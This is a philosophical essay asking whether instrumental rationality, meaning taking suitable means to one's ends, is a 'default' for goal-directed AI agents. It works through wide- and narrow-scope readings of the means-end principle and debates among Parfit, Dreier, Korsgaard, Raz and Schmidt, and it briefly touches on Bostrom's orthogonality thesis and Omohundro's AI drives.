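# Is Instrumental Rationality a Default in Goal-Directed AI Agents?

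## Means, ends and the senses of "default"

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Philosophers often introduce it through examples of failure. In one from Brunero's *Instrumental Rationality, Symmetry and Scope* (2012), a student intends to pass an exam and believes that she will pass only if she studies, but does not intend to study. Nearly everyone who writes on the subject agrees that she is irrational. Many also hold that the requirement she violates needs no defence, while any rule about which ends to have needs a substantial one. We can call this pair of claims the asymmetry. Writers on AI risk often make a similar assumption about machines, that a capable AI agent will be good at finding means but could have almost any ends. Whether this assumption holds for machines depends partly on what people mean when they call instrumental rationality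 the "default", and on a few terms that philosophers have made more precise since the 1970s.

A student is incoherent if she intends to pass a course and believes she must study to pass, but does not study. The intention, the belief and the lack of studying can each be reasonable on its own. Nor does it follow that she ought to study, since the course may be worthless and she may do better to drop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) sets narrow conditions for this kind of incoherence. The agent must believe that the means is necessary. A traveller who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly may simply be planning to go by sea. The agent must also believe that she has to form the intention to take the means now, so a student whose exam is three months away, and who trusts herself to start in time, has made no mistake yet. Finally, she must intend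 the end, not just want it. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* describes someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. This person cannot satisfy both desires but is not irrational, though it would be irrational to intend to finish the paper and then do nothing about it.

An end, or final goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and a means is something it pursues for the sake of something else. Passing an exam is usually a means to a degree or a job, but it serves as an end relative to studying, and the same principles apply at both levels. A means can cause its end, as flicking a switch lights a room, but it can also be part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, or a precondition for it, as registering for a conference is for attending.

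The means-end principle is the norm that one ought to take suitable means to one's ends. Instrumentalism is the view that every requirement of practical reason derives from that principle. Its rival, rationalism, holds that practical reason also sets requirements on which ends to have. Way warns against confusing instrumentalism with the desire-based view, on which what a person has reason to do depends on what she desires. Someone who holds the desire-based view can say that wanting a thing for its own sake gives one a reason to pursue it. That is a claim about reasons for ends, and it does not follow from the means-end principle.

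### Narrow and wide scope

The means-end principle has two readings, which differ in what the "ought" applies to. Let E stand for "the agent intends the end", B for "the agent believes that a certain means is necessary for that end", M for "the agent intends that means", and O for "the agent ought to see to it that".

Narrow scope: (E ∧ B) → O(M)

Wide scope: O((E ∧ B) → M)

On the narrow-scope reading, if you have the end, you ought to take the means. The student intends to pass the exam and believes she needs to study, so as long as she keeps that intention and belief, studying is the only way to do as she ought. On the wide-scope reading, the obligation covers the whole conditional. It forbids only the combination of intending to pass, believing that she needs to study, and not intending to study. She can therefore meet the requirement by forming the intention to study, giving up the intention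 to pass, or losing the belief that she needs to study.

The main argument for the wide-scope reading comes from bad ends. In Way's example, a student intends to pass and believes she can do so only by cheating. On the narrow-scope reading, she ought to cheat merely because she intends to pass. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and many find it very hard to accept. The wide-scope reading avoids this consequence, at least directly, because she can give up on passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives a starker case involving a related principle, that people should intend to do what they believe they ought to do. Ava, an environmental activist, believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. A narrow-scope rule requires her to intend it, whereas a wide-scope rule lets her drop the belief.

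The wide-scope reading also has a problem, because it treats all ways of satisfying the requirement alike, even though some seem less rational than others. A student who talks herself out of the belief that she needs to study seems less rational than one who gives up the exam, who in turn seems less rational than one who studies. Brunero argues that these differences do not refute the wide-scope reading. Many of its defenders say that a separate rule governs what a person may base an attitude on, and that someone who revises a belief about exams merely because she is not studying breaks that rule.

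I find no such easy reply to the problem of fixed ends, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* sets out.

Suppose the cheating student can change neither her intention to pass nor her belief that passing requires cheating. She can then comply with the means-end requirement only by intending to cheat. If people ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought, it again follows that she ought to intend to cheat. Some philosophers respond by rejecting that principle. Such rigid intentions are presumably rare in human beings, but a machine whose programmers had locked its goal in place would always be in this position.

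### Norms on ends

Under a norm on ends, an agent could be at fault for what it pursues, even if it pursued it flawlessly. The standard example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on any future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone, but when he plans ahead he would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. His choice doesn't rest on a factual mistake, since he knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only a name on a conventional calendar.

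Parfit called this pattern of concern irrational. The fact that the agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, and preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. By "irrational" Parfit meant open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He did not think most strange desires were irrational, such as loving cold showers or wanting there to be parsley on the moon, a whim he took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and thought excellent. His clearest examples of irrational concern draw an arbitrary line. Besides the Tuesday case, he described a man who gives generously to disaster victims within a mile of his home and nothing to those a mile and a quarter away.

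The opposing view goes back to David Hume, who held that reasoning deals only with the truth or falsity of beliefs. On his account, a desire cannot be false, so it can be contrary to reason only when it depends on a faulty belief. Parfit replied that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. He also pointed out that any act could be rational under the purely instrumental theory, on which desires are never irrational and a person acts rationally whenever she does what she expects will best satisfy her current desires. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he said that the view he rejected had become dominant in much of philosophy and economics.

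His verdict on the Tuesday man is open to dispute. The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man's indifference, and the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes part of her defence in order to argue against it. On one interpretation that Street considers, the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets the operation he scheduled. A Humean could then criticise the conflict between his earlier and later selves without criticising the end itself. Parfit's wording, on which the man cares about Tuesday's pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives, is compatible with this interpretation.

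The man may choose his means perfectly, whatever is wrong with his ends. He can compare surgeons, submit the paperwork early and schedule the operation for the Tuesday he wants. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes that he "could have impeccable instrumental rationality" and so be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. The case therefore does not threaten Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

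### Coherence and good reasons

The student and the Tuesday man fail in different ways. Structural rationality means having attitudes that fit together, and substantive rationality means responding to good reasons. An observer can detect a structural failure while knowing almost nothing about the agent's circumstances. If someone intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to take it, her attitudes don't fit together, whatever her grades or finances. Whether medical school is a sensible plan for her is a substantive question, and answering it requires facts like these.

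An agent can pass either test and fail the other. A murderer who wants to kill as violently as possible, believes that this calls for a cleaver, and picks one up has attitudes that fit together, even though he lacks adequate reason for his aim. Conversely, someone may have adequate reason for each of her attitudes and still combine them badly. For example, her reasons may permit a trip to the supermarket without requiring it. She intends to go and correctly believes that she must get on her bike to get there, but she does not intend to get on it.

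The distinction between structural and substantive rationality corresponds poorly to the distinction between means and ends. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is plausibly incoherent, and so is someone who intends to do a thing and also intends not to do it, but neither has failed to take a means to an end. An instrumentalist has to derive the requirements to avoid such incoherence from the means-end principle or deny that they are requirements.

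Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and John Broome, have used the word "rationality" only for the structural kind. In that sense, the Tuesday man might be fully rational and still have no good reason for his preference, so part of the disagreement about him may be verbal. Far fewer philosophers restrict the word this way for belief. The orthodox view there is that a person who ignores the evidence is irrational, however coherent her beliefs are.

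### Three senses of "default"

A justificatory default is a position that carries no burden of proof. Criminal courts, for example, presume innocence, so the prosecution has to prove guilt and the defendant doesn't have to prove anything. The asymmetry is a claim about this kind of default. The philosopher Robert Nozick made another such claim when he called instrumental rationality the default theory of rationality.

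A constitutive default is a feature something must have to count as a certain kind of thing, such as an agent. The usual model is a game. According to Hanson (2024), in *How and When to be a Constitutivist*, part of playing chess is being subject to certain norms, such as not missing an opportunity to checkmate. A player who misses one is still playing chess, but badly. *Constitutivism and Inescapable Agency* (2009) observes that someone who systematically ignores the standards of chess is not a chess player at all. Some philosophers think agency works similarly, and that a thing with no tendency to take means to any end would have no intentions. The exam student is not a counterexample to this view, because a single lapse is like a single missed checkmate.

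A predictive default is behavior to expect from a system unless something prevents it. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies, such as improving themselves. He called these "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom shared the underlying idea but disliked the word, since we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so serves many of their goals.

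None of these defaults entails another. The presumption of innocence would stand even in a court where nine in ten defendants were guilty, so it is not a prediction. It is not constitutive either, since a guilty defendant is still a defendant. Predicting a behaviour does not justify it. Parfit described the bias towards the near, which is caring more about the nearer future, as extremely common, and the many writers who call it irrational can still expect it in the next person they meet. Nor is the bias constitutive of agency, since a person who cared equally about every future day would still be an agent. Chess players must aim at checkmate, but this does not settle whether anyone has a reason to play chess. Nor can anyone predict from the rules alone that a toddler pushing pieces around a board will aim at checkmate, because the rules don't determine whether the toddler is playing chess.

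Arguments about AI can shift between these senses of "default" without justification. Even if the means-end principle needs no defence, nothing follows about how a machine will behave. And if anything that counts as an agent must take means to its ends at least some of the time, it is still an open question whether a given AI system is an agent and how far it exceeds that minimum. Forecasting a system's behaviour requires evidence about how people made it and what it does.

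AI systems differ a great deal in whether anyone writes their goals and planning procedures into them. In a hand-built planner, programmers write both the goal and the procedure that searches for actions leading to it. A classic chess program has a formula that scores positions and a search that looks ahead for moves with high scores. Bostrom notes that if the designers have succeeded in making such a system stably pursue the goal they set, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. A language model is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training, and nobody writes a goal or a planner into it by hand. Its developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, and train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or takes actions, a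 scoring process rates the results, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make highly rated behaviour more likely. The score shapes the model, but the model does not necessarily have a high score as its end. Its developers have to find out what ends it has, if any, and how reliably it takes the means to them.

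## Whether the means-end principle needs a justification

Philosophers often ask why anyone should do what morality requires, but seldom ask why anyone should take the means to her ends. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, observes that nearly everyone treats the step from goals to reasons as "automatic". On this view, if an action would serve a person's goals, that alone gives her a reason to do it. Many of the same people want something more before they grant that she has a reason to do what morality requires. Jollimore traces the word "automatic" to Philippa Foot's "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), which compares morality with etiquette. A club's rules apply to a member whether or not they serve his ends, but he may have no reason to follow them. So the fact that a moral rule applies to everyone does not yet show that everyone has a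 reason to obey it.

Kant had encouraged the same attitude to means. He argued for the authority of the moral law, but wrote that the rule about means "requires no special discussion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this claim helps instrumentalists and that several philosophers have challenged it. Anyone puzzled by how the natural world could contain a fact that people ought to keep promises should be just as puzzled by how it could contain a fact that they ought to take the means to their ends.

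Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, separates two claims that the word "automatic" can also cover. Pure instrumentalism is the claim that anyone who has a reason for an end has a reason for the means to it. It leaves open where the reason for the end came from, and Kant could accept it as easily as Hume's followers do. The thesis of desire-based reasons, which is the desire-based view described earlier, is that reasons ultimately come from what the agent wants or values. Only this thesis implies that people get reasons just by having ends, and rationalists reject it.

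Hubin thinks pure instrumentalism is a conceptual truth, though it has apparent counterexamples. In one, the Devil offers a thirsty hiker in the desert a cold ale in exchange for her child's soul. She has a reason to drink the ale, but she seems to have no reason to hand over the soul. Hubin replies that she may have a reason to do so, but one so heavily outweighed that it would be odd to mention it, or she may never have had a reason to get the ale in that way.

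The corresponding claim about what people ought to do is more doubtful. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he can do so only if he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. So perhaps he ought not to accept, even though accepting is a necessary means to something he ought to do. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that Procrastinate could not then do everything he ought to, since he cannot both decline the commission and write the review.

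### Dreier's regress

James Dreier's "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997) contains the best-known argument that the means-end rule has a special status. Jollimore reports Dreier's version of the rule as saying that if you desire something and believe that an action will bring it about, you ought to do that action. Suppose Ann has a toothache, wants it to stop, and believes that seeing a dentist would stop it. But she does not accept the rule, so her desire and belief do not motivate her to see one. How could anyone give her a reason to go?

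A follower of Hume can say that a desire to follow a rule gives someone a reason to follow it, and this works for most other rules. Someone who does not care about honesty, for example, will get a reason to tell the truth if she acquires a desire to be honest. Now suppose that Ann acquires a desire to follow the means-end rule. She believes that going to the dentist would satisfy this desire too, since the rule requires her to go. But for the new desire to get her there, she has to act on a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, which is what she failed to do about the toothache. A further desire, to apply the rule to her desire to follow the rule, would not help, because she would have to act on that desire in the same way.

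Dreier concludes that nobody can give reasons to a person who does not already accept the means-end rule. In a 2001 version of the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he infers that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

The argument has the same structure as a dialogue from 1895 by the author of *Alice in Wonderland*. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagines a tortoise that accepts two premises about a triangle:

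(A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.

The Tortoise will not accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles therefore asks it to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise grants that too. Some months later, Achilles is still writing and has reached about a thousand and one steps. The Tortoise already has the premises it needs but has to draw the inference, and adding more premises does not do that for it. Likewise, Ann needs to act on her desires, and giving her more desires does not help.

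The regress shows that the means-end rule cannot be just one more thing a person wants. Brunero (2005) explains that instrumental rationality involves a commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means, and that this commitment cannot itself be one of the items to combine. He denies that this supports instrumentalism. One reason to agree with him is that the regress also arises for rules that have nothing to do with means. For example, if someone believes she ought to apologise but does not intend to, it will not help her to also believe that she ought to intend whatever she believes she ought to do, because she already fails to form intentions from such beliefs.

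The regress also does not show that other rules depend on desires. Honesty can guide Ann through a desire to be honest, while the means-end rule cannot guide her through a desire to follow it, but this does not mean that honesty can guide her only through a desire. Rationalists can accept every step of the regress and still think that Ann could have a reason to tell the truth regardless of what she wants.

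Jollimore replies to Dreier by comparing reasons for action with reasons for belief. The Tortoise refuses to infer, so no argument can lead it to a new belief. If Dreier's reasoning were sound, we might also expect the only ultimate reasons for belief to come from applying rules of inference to what one already believes. But the available evidence may give a person reason to believe something even if they will not draw the inference. Jollimore adds that rules of inference need some beliefs as input, so people must get their starting beliefs in another way. Reasoning about means similarly needs ends to start from, and the regress leaves open whether there are reasons for having those ends.

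Jollimore concedes that it would be a stretch to call someone irrational for rejecting the conclusions of science, though the person may well be unreasonable. He suggests that the same could be said of someone who rejects moral reasons. On this view, neither a person who does not care about morality nor one who thinks the earth is flat is irrational. Few people would conclude from this that the astronomical evidence gives the flat-earther no reason to change his mind.

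Other philosophers have used the regress differently. Peter Railton used it against a sceptic who asks why she should be practically rational at all. He argued that by asking, she shows that she wants to know whether rationality would serve her ends, and that because of the regress she cannot treat this commitment to serving her ends as one more end she could drop. The sceptic can reply that she regards it as a capacity she has and wants to know why she should exercise it. Christine Korsgaard, who is not an instrumentalist, used a similar regress against realists, who think it is simply a fact that people ought to take the means to their ends. She argued that one can always ask why one should apply that fact to one's own actions. A realist may answer that anyone who asks this has not understood what such a fact is.

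### Whether the principle can stand alone

Korsgaard objects to instrumentalism more directly in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). She argues that the means-end principle cannot stand alone, because nothing requires people to take the means to their ends unless some norms direct them to adopt certain ends. If pure instrumentalism were the whole of practical reason, reasons for taking means would have to come from reasons for ends, but there would be no reasons for ends.

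An instrumentalist can reply that people ought to pursue what they want. Korsgaard answers with a dilemma. If what a person wants is simply whatever she ends up doing, she cannot fail to do it, and a principle that nobody can violate does not guide anyone. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, compares such a principle to the king in *The Little Prince*, who says that even the stars obey him but, when asked to command a sunset, checks an almanac and promises to command it for when the sun will set anyway. But if what a person really wants can differ from what she does, the instrumentalist has to hold that she ought to do what she really wants, which Korsgaard says goes beyond instrumental rationality.

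Hubin thinks the king's predicament is easy to avoid. He describes Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and tries to get it by keeping the peace. But her mother will change only if Amelia stands up to her. Amelia's ends therefore give her a reason not to keep the peace, and an instrumentalist can tell her so. Hubin also concedes part of Korsgaard's other point: the instrumentalist does rely on the thesis of desire-based reasons, which is not a principle about means. But Hubin denies that the thesis needs further grounding.

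He explains why with a dispute in legal philosophy. Legal positivists hold that law is entirely a human product, and that a statute is valid if a legislature enacted it in accordance with some more basic law. Hans Kelsen held that we presuppose the validity of the most basic law. H. L. A. Hart thought it was a mistake to ask what makes that law valid. In his view the basic rule determines what "valid" means within a legal system, so it is neither valid nor invalid itself, and people simply accept it. To say that we assume its validity but cannot prove it is like saying that we assume, but cannot prove, that the standard metre bar in Paris is correct. Hubin gives a person's ultimate ends the role of Hart's basic rule, so they are neither rational nor irrational. To call an action rationally advisable is only to say that it stands in the right relation to those ends.

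Hubin openly acknowledges a drawback of his answer to Korsgaard. To say that someone ought, in this sense, to take efficient means to her ends is to say little more than that those means would promote her ends, without recommending anything. For example, Hubin would urge people with the fundamental values of the National Socialist Party to act against the reasons that, in his sense, they have.

The obvious reply is that other norms can be groundless in the same way. One could say that an action is morally required if it stands in the right relation to a basic moral standard, and that the standard itself is neither moral nor immoral. If the means-end principle needs no justification on these terms, neither does morality, and the asymmetry disappears. Hubin's earlier paper contains a response. A person can dismiss the charge that she is immoral by saying that she doesn't care about morality,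 but she can't dismiss the charge that she is neglecting her own ends in this way, because she does care about them. This difference is real, but it concerns which charge is likely to move her. A gangster is more likely to listen to advice about running his business than to advice about closing it, but this does not show that he ought to follow the first and ignore the second.

Korsgaard's own account does not rest on brute facts about desire. On her view, as Wallace (2001) describes it, someone who chooses an action accepts a law about which features of their circumstances give them reason to do it. Accepting that law commits them to the moral law as well as to taking the necessary means. This account has difficulty with ends that people have but do not endorse. For example, a man might intend to smoke out of habit and see nothing good in it. If he believes he must first find his lighter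 but does not look for it, he seems as incoherent as anyone else who fails to take the means to their end, yet he has accepted no such law.

Korsgaard also argues that someone who always lets timidity, idleness or depression keep her from pursuing her ends never really wills anything, and so does not exist as an agent. Niko Kolodny and others have replied that this argument gives people a reason to avoid only the lapses that would threaten their agency. It does not explain what is wrong with the student's failure to study for this exam.

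In *Practical Nihilism*, Elijah Millgram finds a different gap in Korsgaard's argument. Suppose she is right that instrumentalism is unstable, and that its supporters must either accept more norms or give up the one they have. Her conclusion follows only if they cannot take the second option, nihilism about practical reason, and Millgram argues that they can. This is a good objection to Korsgaard, but it doesn't support the asymmetry between the means-end principle and norms on ends. The means-end principle loses its privileged position on either option, because its supporters must accept norms on ends as well or give up both.

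### Wicked ends

Whatever its source, the means-end principle has to give an acceptable result when the end is wicked. The narrow-scope reading faces the bootstrapping problem in such cases, as it did with the student who could pass only by cheating. In a more extreme example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. He may have had no reason to kill his rival before he decided to keep power, but on the narrow-scope reading, that decision gives him one.

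Stephen White objects in *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) that if adopting an end automatically gave people a reason to pursue it, they could create reasons for themselves by an act of will. He says this conflicts with the function of reasons in guiding deliberation and choice. David Sobel argues in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* that there would also be a sense in which nobody could go wrong in deciding what to aim at.

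The principle is hard to accept even in a weaker form, on which the ruler has only some reason to intend the murder and much stronger reasons not to. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, remarks that a would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason to poison his victim just by adopting the goal of killing him. The weaker principle also fails to explain what is wrong with incoherence, because people have some reason to do many things they never do, and usually they are not at fault.

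Most philosophers who want to keep the principle prefer the wide-scope reading, which Rippon (2011) defends in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*. On this reading, the ruler can comply by giving up his intention to stay in power. This is consistent with Way's (2012) view, in *Rationality, instrumental*, that a person ought not to take means that would be wicked or crazy.

The problem can still return, because intending the murder is one way of complying with the wide-scope requirement. If a reason to do something is always some reason to do whatever would be sufficient for it, then the ruler has some reason to intend the murder.

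A defender of the wide-scope reading can reject this supposition about sufficient means, and has independent grounds for doing so. A hungry man has a reason to relieve his hunger pangs, and killing himself would relieve them, but it is hard to believe that this gives him any reason to kill himself. Ryan Millsap has also shown that the supposition leads to absurdity if a reason to do something is always some reason to do whatever is necessary for it. Suppose that you have a reason to phone your mother. You cannot phone her without either phoning her or setting fire to the curtains, so you have some reason to do at least one of the two. Setting fire to the curtains would be sufficient for that, so you have some reason to set fire to the curtains. The same steps would give you a reason to do anything at all.

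So the wide-scope reading handles wicked ends fairly well, but it changes what needs a justification. Kolodny asks what reason there is to avoid the combination of attitudes that it forbids. It isn't enough to answer that people do better if they are generally disposed to be coherent, because a disposition can be worth having even if there is no reason to act on it on every occasion, and the ruler's case may be one of the exceptions.

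Philosophers have offered several answers. Way suggests that someone who intends an end but not the means wastes psychological resources, for instance by monitoring his progress towards something he is not going to achieve. Alex Worsnip thinks it is simply fitting to treat incoherent combinations as off-limits in deliberation. Michael Bratman argues that people have a reason to govern their own lives, and that someone who is incoherent about means fails to do so on that occasion. He thinks this reason is as basic as the reasons not to torture and to care for one's children. If he is right, the justification for the means-end principle depends on something that people have reason to value whatever else they want. His defence is therefore little help to anyone who accepts the principle because it seems to require no commitments about what people have reason to value.

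### Scepticism about a separate norm

Raz thinks the search for a special justification starts from a mistake. He accepts that people have reasons to take means, but he denies that these reasons come from having ends. According to his facilitative principle, anyone with an undefeated reason to do something has a reason to follow one of the plans that would make it possible. His example is Annabel, who cares only about her career and feeds her two-year-old only if its cries disturb her or she fears prosecution. Annabel has a reason to feed the child properly, and therefore a reason to buy food, though feeding it is not one of her ends. The murderer, by contrast, has the end but no reason to take the means.

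Raz holds that reasons for means depend on what is worth doing. Adopting an end can still affect your reasons indirectly. If you choose between two equally good films and buy a ticket for one, you have a better reason to see that one, but because you hold the ticket rather than because you chose the film.

Raz still has to explain why a poisoner who fails to take the means to his end seems irrational in the same way as a doctor who does so. He answers that the poisoner's rational capacities are not working properly. These capacities are valuable because they generally help people do what they have reason to do, much as good eyesight helps them find their way around. That does not make every exercise of them valuable, and everyone should hope that the poisoner's capacities fail. Critics reply that incoherent people feel some pressure to change their minds, and that others advise them to. It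 is unclear why incoherence would seem to call for a response if it were only a malfunction.

Kolodny explains this pressure by arguing that someone who is incoherent about means has always made some other mistake, though the mistake need not lie in any single attitude. Someone choosing between two equally good cans of beans may intend to take the left one or not, as she likes. But if she intends to take it and does not intend to reach for it, her first intention is pointless and has some disadvantage, so she would do better to drop it or to reach. When she notices this, she comes to believe that she has reason to make some particular change, and this belief produces the pressure. The means-end principle seems to have authority only because she already thinks her other reasons require the change, and she could be wrong about that.

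The most awkward case for Kolodny is a woman who intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up the idea. Instead, she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to do it. This goes against both her reasons and her own view of them, so on Kolodny's account she gets no credit for it. Yet she now seems to satisfy a requirement she was violating before. Supporters of a separate means-end norm can treat this as evidence for it. Raz could reply that she is now functioning better in one respect but has not done anything she ought to have done. The example supports the norm only if this reply leaves something out, and it is not clear what.

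In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan thinks that Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of the broader worries about coherence that Kolodny and Broome explored, but that instrumental rationality also has problems of its own. He uses "instrumental" in its everyday sense, for reasoning that ends in an intention to use something as a means of bringing about a result. He argues that much of what philosophers call instrumental reasoning isn't instrumental in this sense. If I intend to respect your privacy and so decide to knock before I enter your room, knocking is what respecting your privacy consists in on this occasion, not a means of producing respect. Going to the park puts you in a position to fly a kite, but it is not a means of flying it. Sylvan proposes that the intention to knock is rational because it expresses something I value, and he extends this explanation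 to cases that do look instrumental.

Part of this disagreement is verbal, since Hubin and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deliberately count parts and preconditions as means. The extension to properly instrumental cases is more ambitious. In Sylvan's example, a person intends to bring about peace, believes that disarmament would help, and comes to intend disarmament. She plausibly does this because she values peace. But the habitual smoker sees no value in his cigarette, and he still seems incoherent if he will not look for his lighter. Sylvan needs another explanation of what is wrong with him.

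In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay doubts every version of the norm. He argues that a genuine norm about means must be one that people can violate and can reasonably be expected to follow, and that no interpretation meets both conditions. If a person's ends include everything she wants, violations are common, since plenty of people want a BMW without intending to do the work that would pay for one, but it would be unreasonable to expect them to intend that work. If her ends include only what she intends, it is reasonable to expect her to intend the means, but perhaps only because someone who did not intend them would not really intend the end, and so would not be violating the norm.

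John Broome's example of a hotel fire challenges this last step. A guest knows that the hotel is burning and that he can escape only through the window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. Finlay can say that this man did not really intend to live, which is not absurd given the singing. That reply is less convincing for a guest who is too deep in grief to move. She may have booked a train home for the next morning and may still hope that someone will come for her. If she intends to live, she is violating a norm about means, which leaves something for a theory of instrumental rationality to explain.

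## Whether rules about ends carry the heavier burden of proof

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick called instrumental rationality "the default theory" because every theory of rationality includes it. Followers of Hume disagree with followers of Parfit about whether a man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays is irrational. But both would find fault with him if he intended to have an operation on a Tuesday, knew he had to book it now, and didn't do so. On Nozick's view, writers on rationality can therefore assume the means-end principle but have to argue for any rule about ends they add.

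Nozick did not conclude that rationality requires nothing beyond instrumental rationality, and he went on to propose conditions for rational goals. Macleod also notes in *Instrumental Rationality and the Instrumental Doctrine* that Nozick qualified his support for instrumental rationality, writing that he had no doubt about its legitimacy, "at least in the case of instrumental rationality directed toward rational goals".

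Nozick's argument supports at most the means-end principle. Instrumentalism, as Fehige (2001) defines it, also denies that ends can be more or less rational. Rationalists reject that denial, so not every theory includes it.

### The extra claim in instrumentalism

Thomas Schmidt's *Instrumentalism about Practical Reason: Not by Default* (2016) replies to the argument that we should accept instrumentalism unless rationalists can defend their view. According to this argument, instrumentalists and rationalists both accept the means-end principle, but rationalists add requirements on ends, so they claim more and need more support.

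Schmidt first objects that instrumentalism contains a "that's it" clause, the claim that the means-end principle is all there is to practical reason. Rationalism in its usual form entails the means-end principle, so the principle is a safer claim than rationalism. But instrumentalism contradicts rationalism, so neither is a more cautious version of the other. Suppose two flatmates agree that there is milk in the fridge. One thinks there is also butter, and the other thinks there is nothing else. The second flatmate's claim is no more modest than the first's, and checking it would require looking on every shelf. The modest position is to accept that there is milk and leave the rest open. Someone who takes that position on practical reason is not an instrumentalist, because she has not ruled out that the Tuesday man is irrational.

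Schmidt also doubts that the two sides share the principle, because they have reason to read it differently. Instrumentalists have reason to prefer narrow scope because people can usually satisfy the wide-scope principle by giving up the end. If every requirement came from that principle, practical reason would hardly ever require anyone to do anything in particular. Rationalists have reason to prefer wide scope because the narrow-scope reading implies that a man who aims to kill ought to take the means to killing, which is hard to reconcile with a norm that forbids the aim. The two sides still agree to some extent, since the exam student is at fault on either reading.

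Some rationalists may drop the principle altogether. Raz thinks that merely having an end never gives us reasons for the means. Sylvan cites Jean Hampton for a thoroughly non-instrumental view, but adds that philosophers who accept requirements of coherence seldom leave out coherence about means. Macleod keeps a principle about means but changes it. His "linkage thesis" is that a strategy is rational only if the end it serves is rational. He asks whether we should call a sadistic dentist's methods rational just because they hurt patients efficiently.

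Macleod's main argument for the linkage thesis starts from ends that people pursue only for the sake of something further. Suppose a runner wants to win a race only because winning would qualify her for a championship, and then learns that the organisers have cancelled the championship. Winning is no longer a sensible aim for her, and neither is training hard for it. Macleod thinks instrumentalists must accept the linkage thesis in such cases, and he asks why final ends should be any different. Instrumentalists have a fairly good answer, which is that the training has become pointless because it no longer serves anything the runner wants for its own sake. They can say this without judging any final end. But Macleod's criticism of Nozick doesn't depend on this argument. Anyone who holds the linkage thesis, for whatever reason, cannot simply add an account of ends to the instrumentalist's account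 of means.

### Requirements and permissions

Even if rationalists accept everything instrumentalists require and then require more, Schmidt points out that instrumentalists would then permit more. An aim is permissible just when nothing requires people not to have it, so instrumentalists permit any aim that rationalists forbid and they do not. For example, Parfit condemned the Tuesday man's preference, while an instrumentalist permits it, provided that it serves the man's other ends no worse. Both make claims about what practical reason allows, and Schmidt argues that permissions need support just as requirements do.

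In a free society, people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and those who want a new prohibition have to justify it. This presumption of liberty does not exempt permissions from the burden of proof, because it exists to protect people from coercion, and calling a person's aim irrational does not coerce him. The presumption is also a moral and political principle that needs its own defence.

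Simplicity can favour the theory with fewer requirements when both theories explain the evidence equally well, but here the two sides disagree about the evidence, including the case of the Tuesday man. It also isn't clear which theory is simpler. A rationalist might start from a single basic requirement, to do what one has most reason to do, and try to derive the rest from it.

A more promising argument is that whoever claims that something exists should provide the evidence. If one zoologist reports a new species of bear and another doubts it, we ask the first for a specimen. This rule works best when the thing would be surprising given what we already know, or when people have searched for it and found nothing. It is not obvious that norms about ends meet either condition, since people criticise one another's aims all the time and often think they are giving reasons. So the argument also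 needs the premise that such norms would not fit with the rest of what we understand about the world.

Schmidt's four characters help separate the two kinds of criticism. A clever killer chooses a poison that works, and a stupid killer chooses one he could easily have learned was harmless. A clever philanthropist gives to a charity that saves lives, and a stupid one gives to an obvious fraud.

| Character | Means-end principle | Norm against murderous ends |
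|---|---|---|
| Clever philanthropist | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Stupid philanthropist | Violates | Satisfies |
| Clever killer | Satisfies | Violates |
| Stupid killer | Violates | Violates |

The means-end principle explains what is wrong with the two stupid characters, and the norm on ends explains what is wrong with the two killers. Instrumentalists have to say that the clever killer complies with practical reason as fully as the clever philanthropist does, unless killing frustrates one of his other ends. They may be right, but this is a substantial verdict about him, and everyone's criticism of the stupid philanthropist does not support it. The stupid killer also shows why it matters how we read the means-end principle. On the narrow-scope reading he ought to find a better poison, while on the wide-scope reading he could correct both faults at once by giving up the murder.

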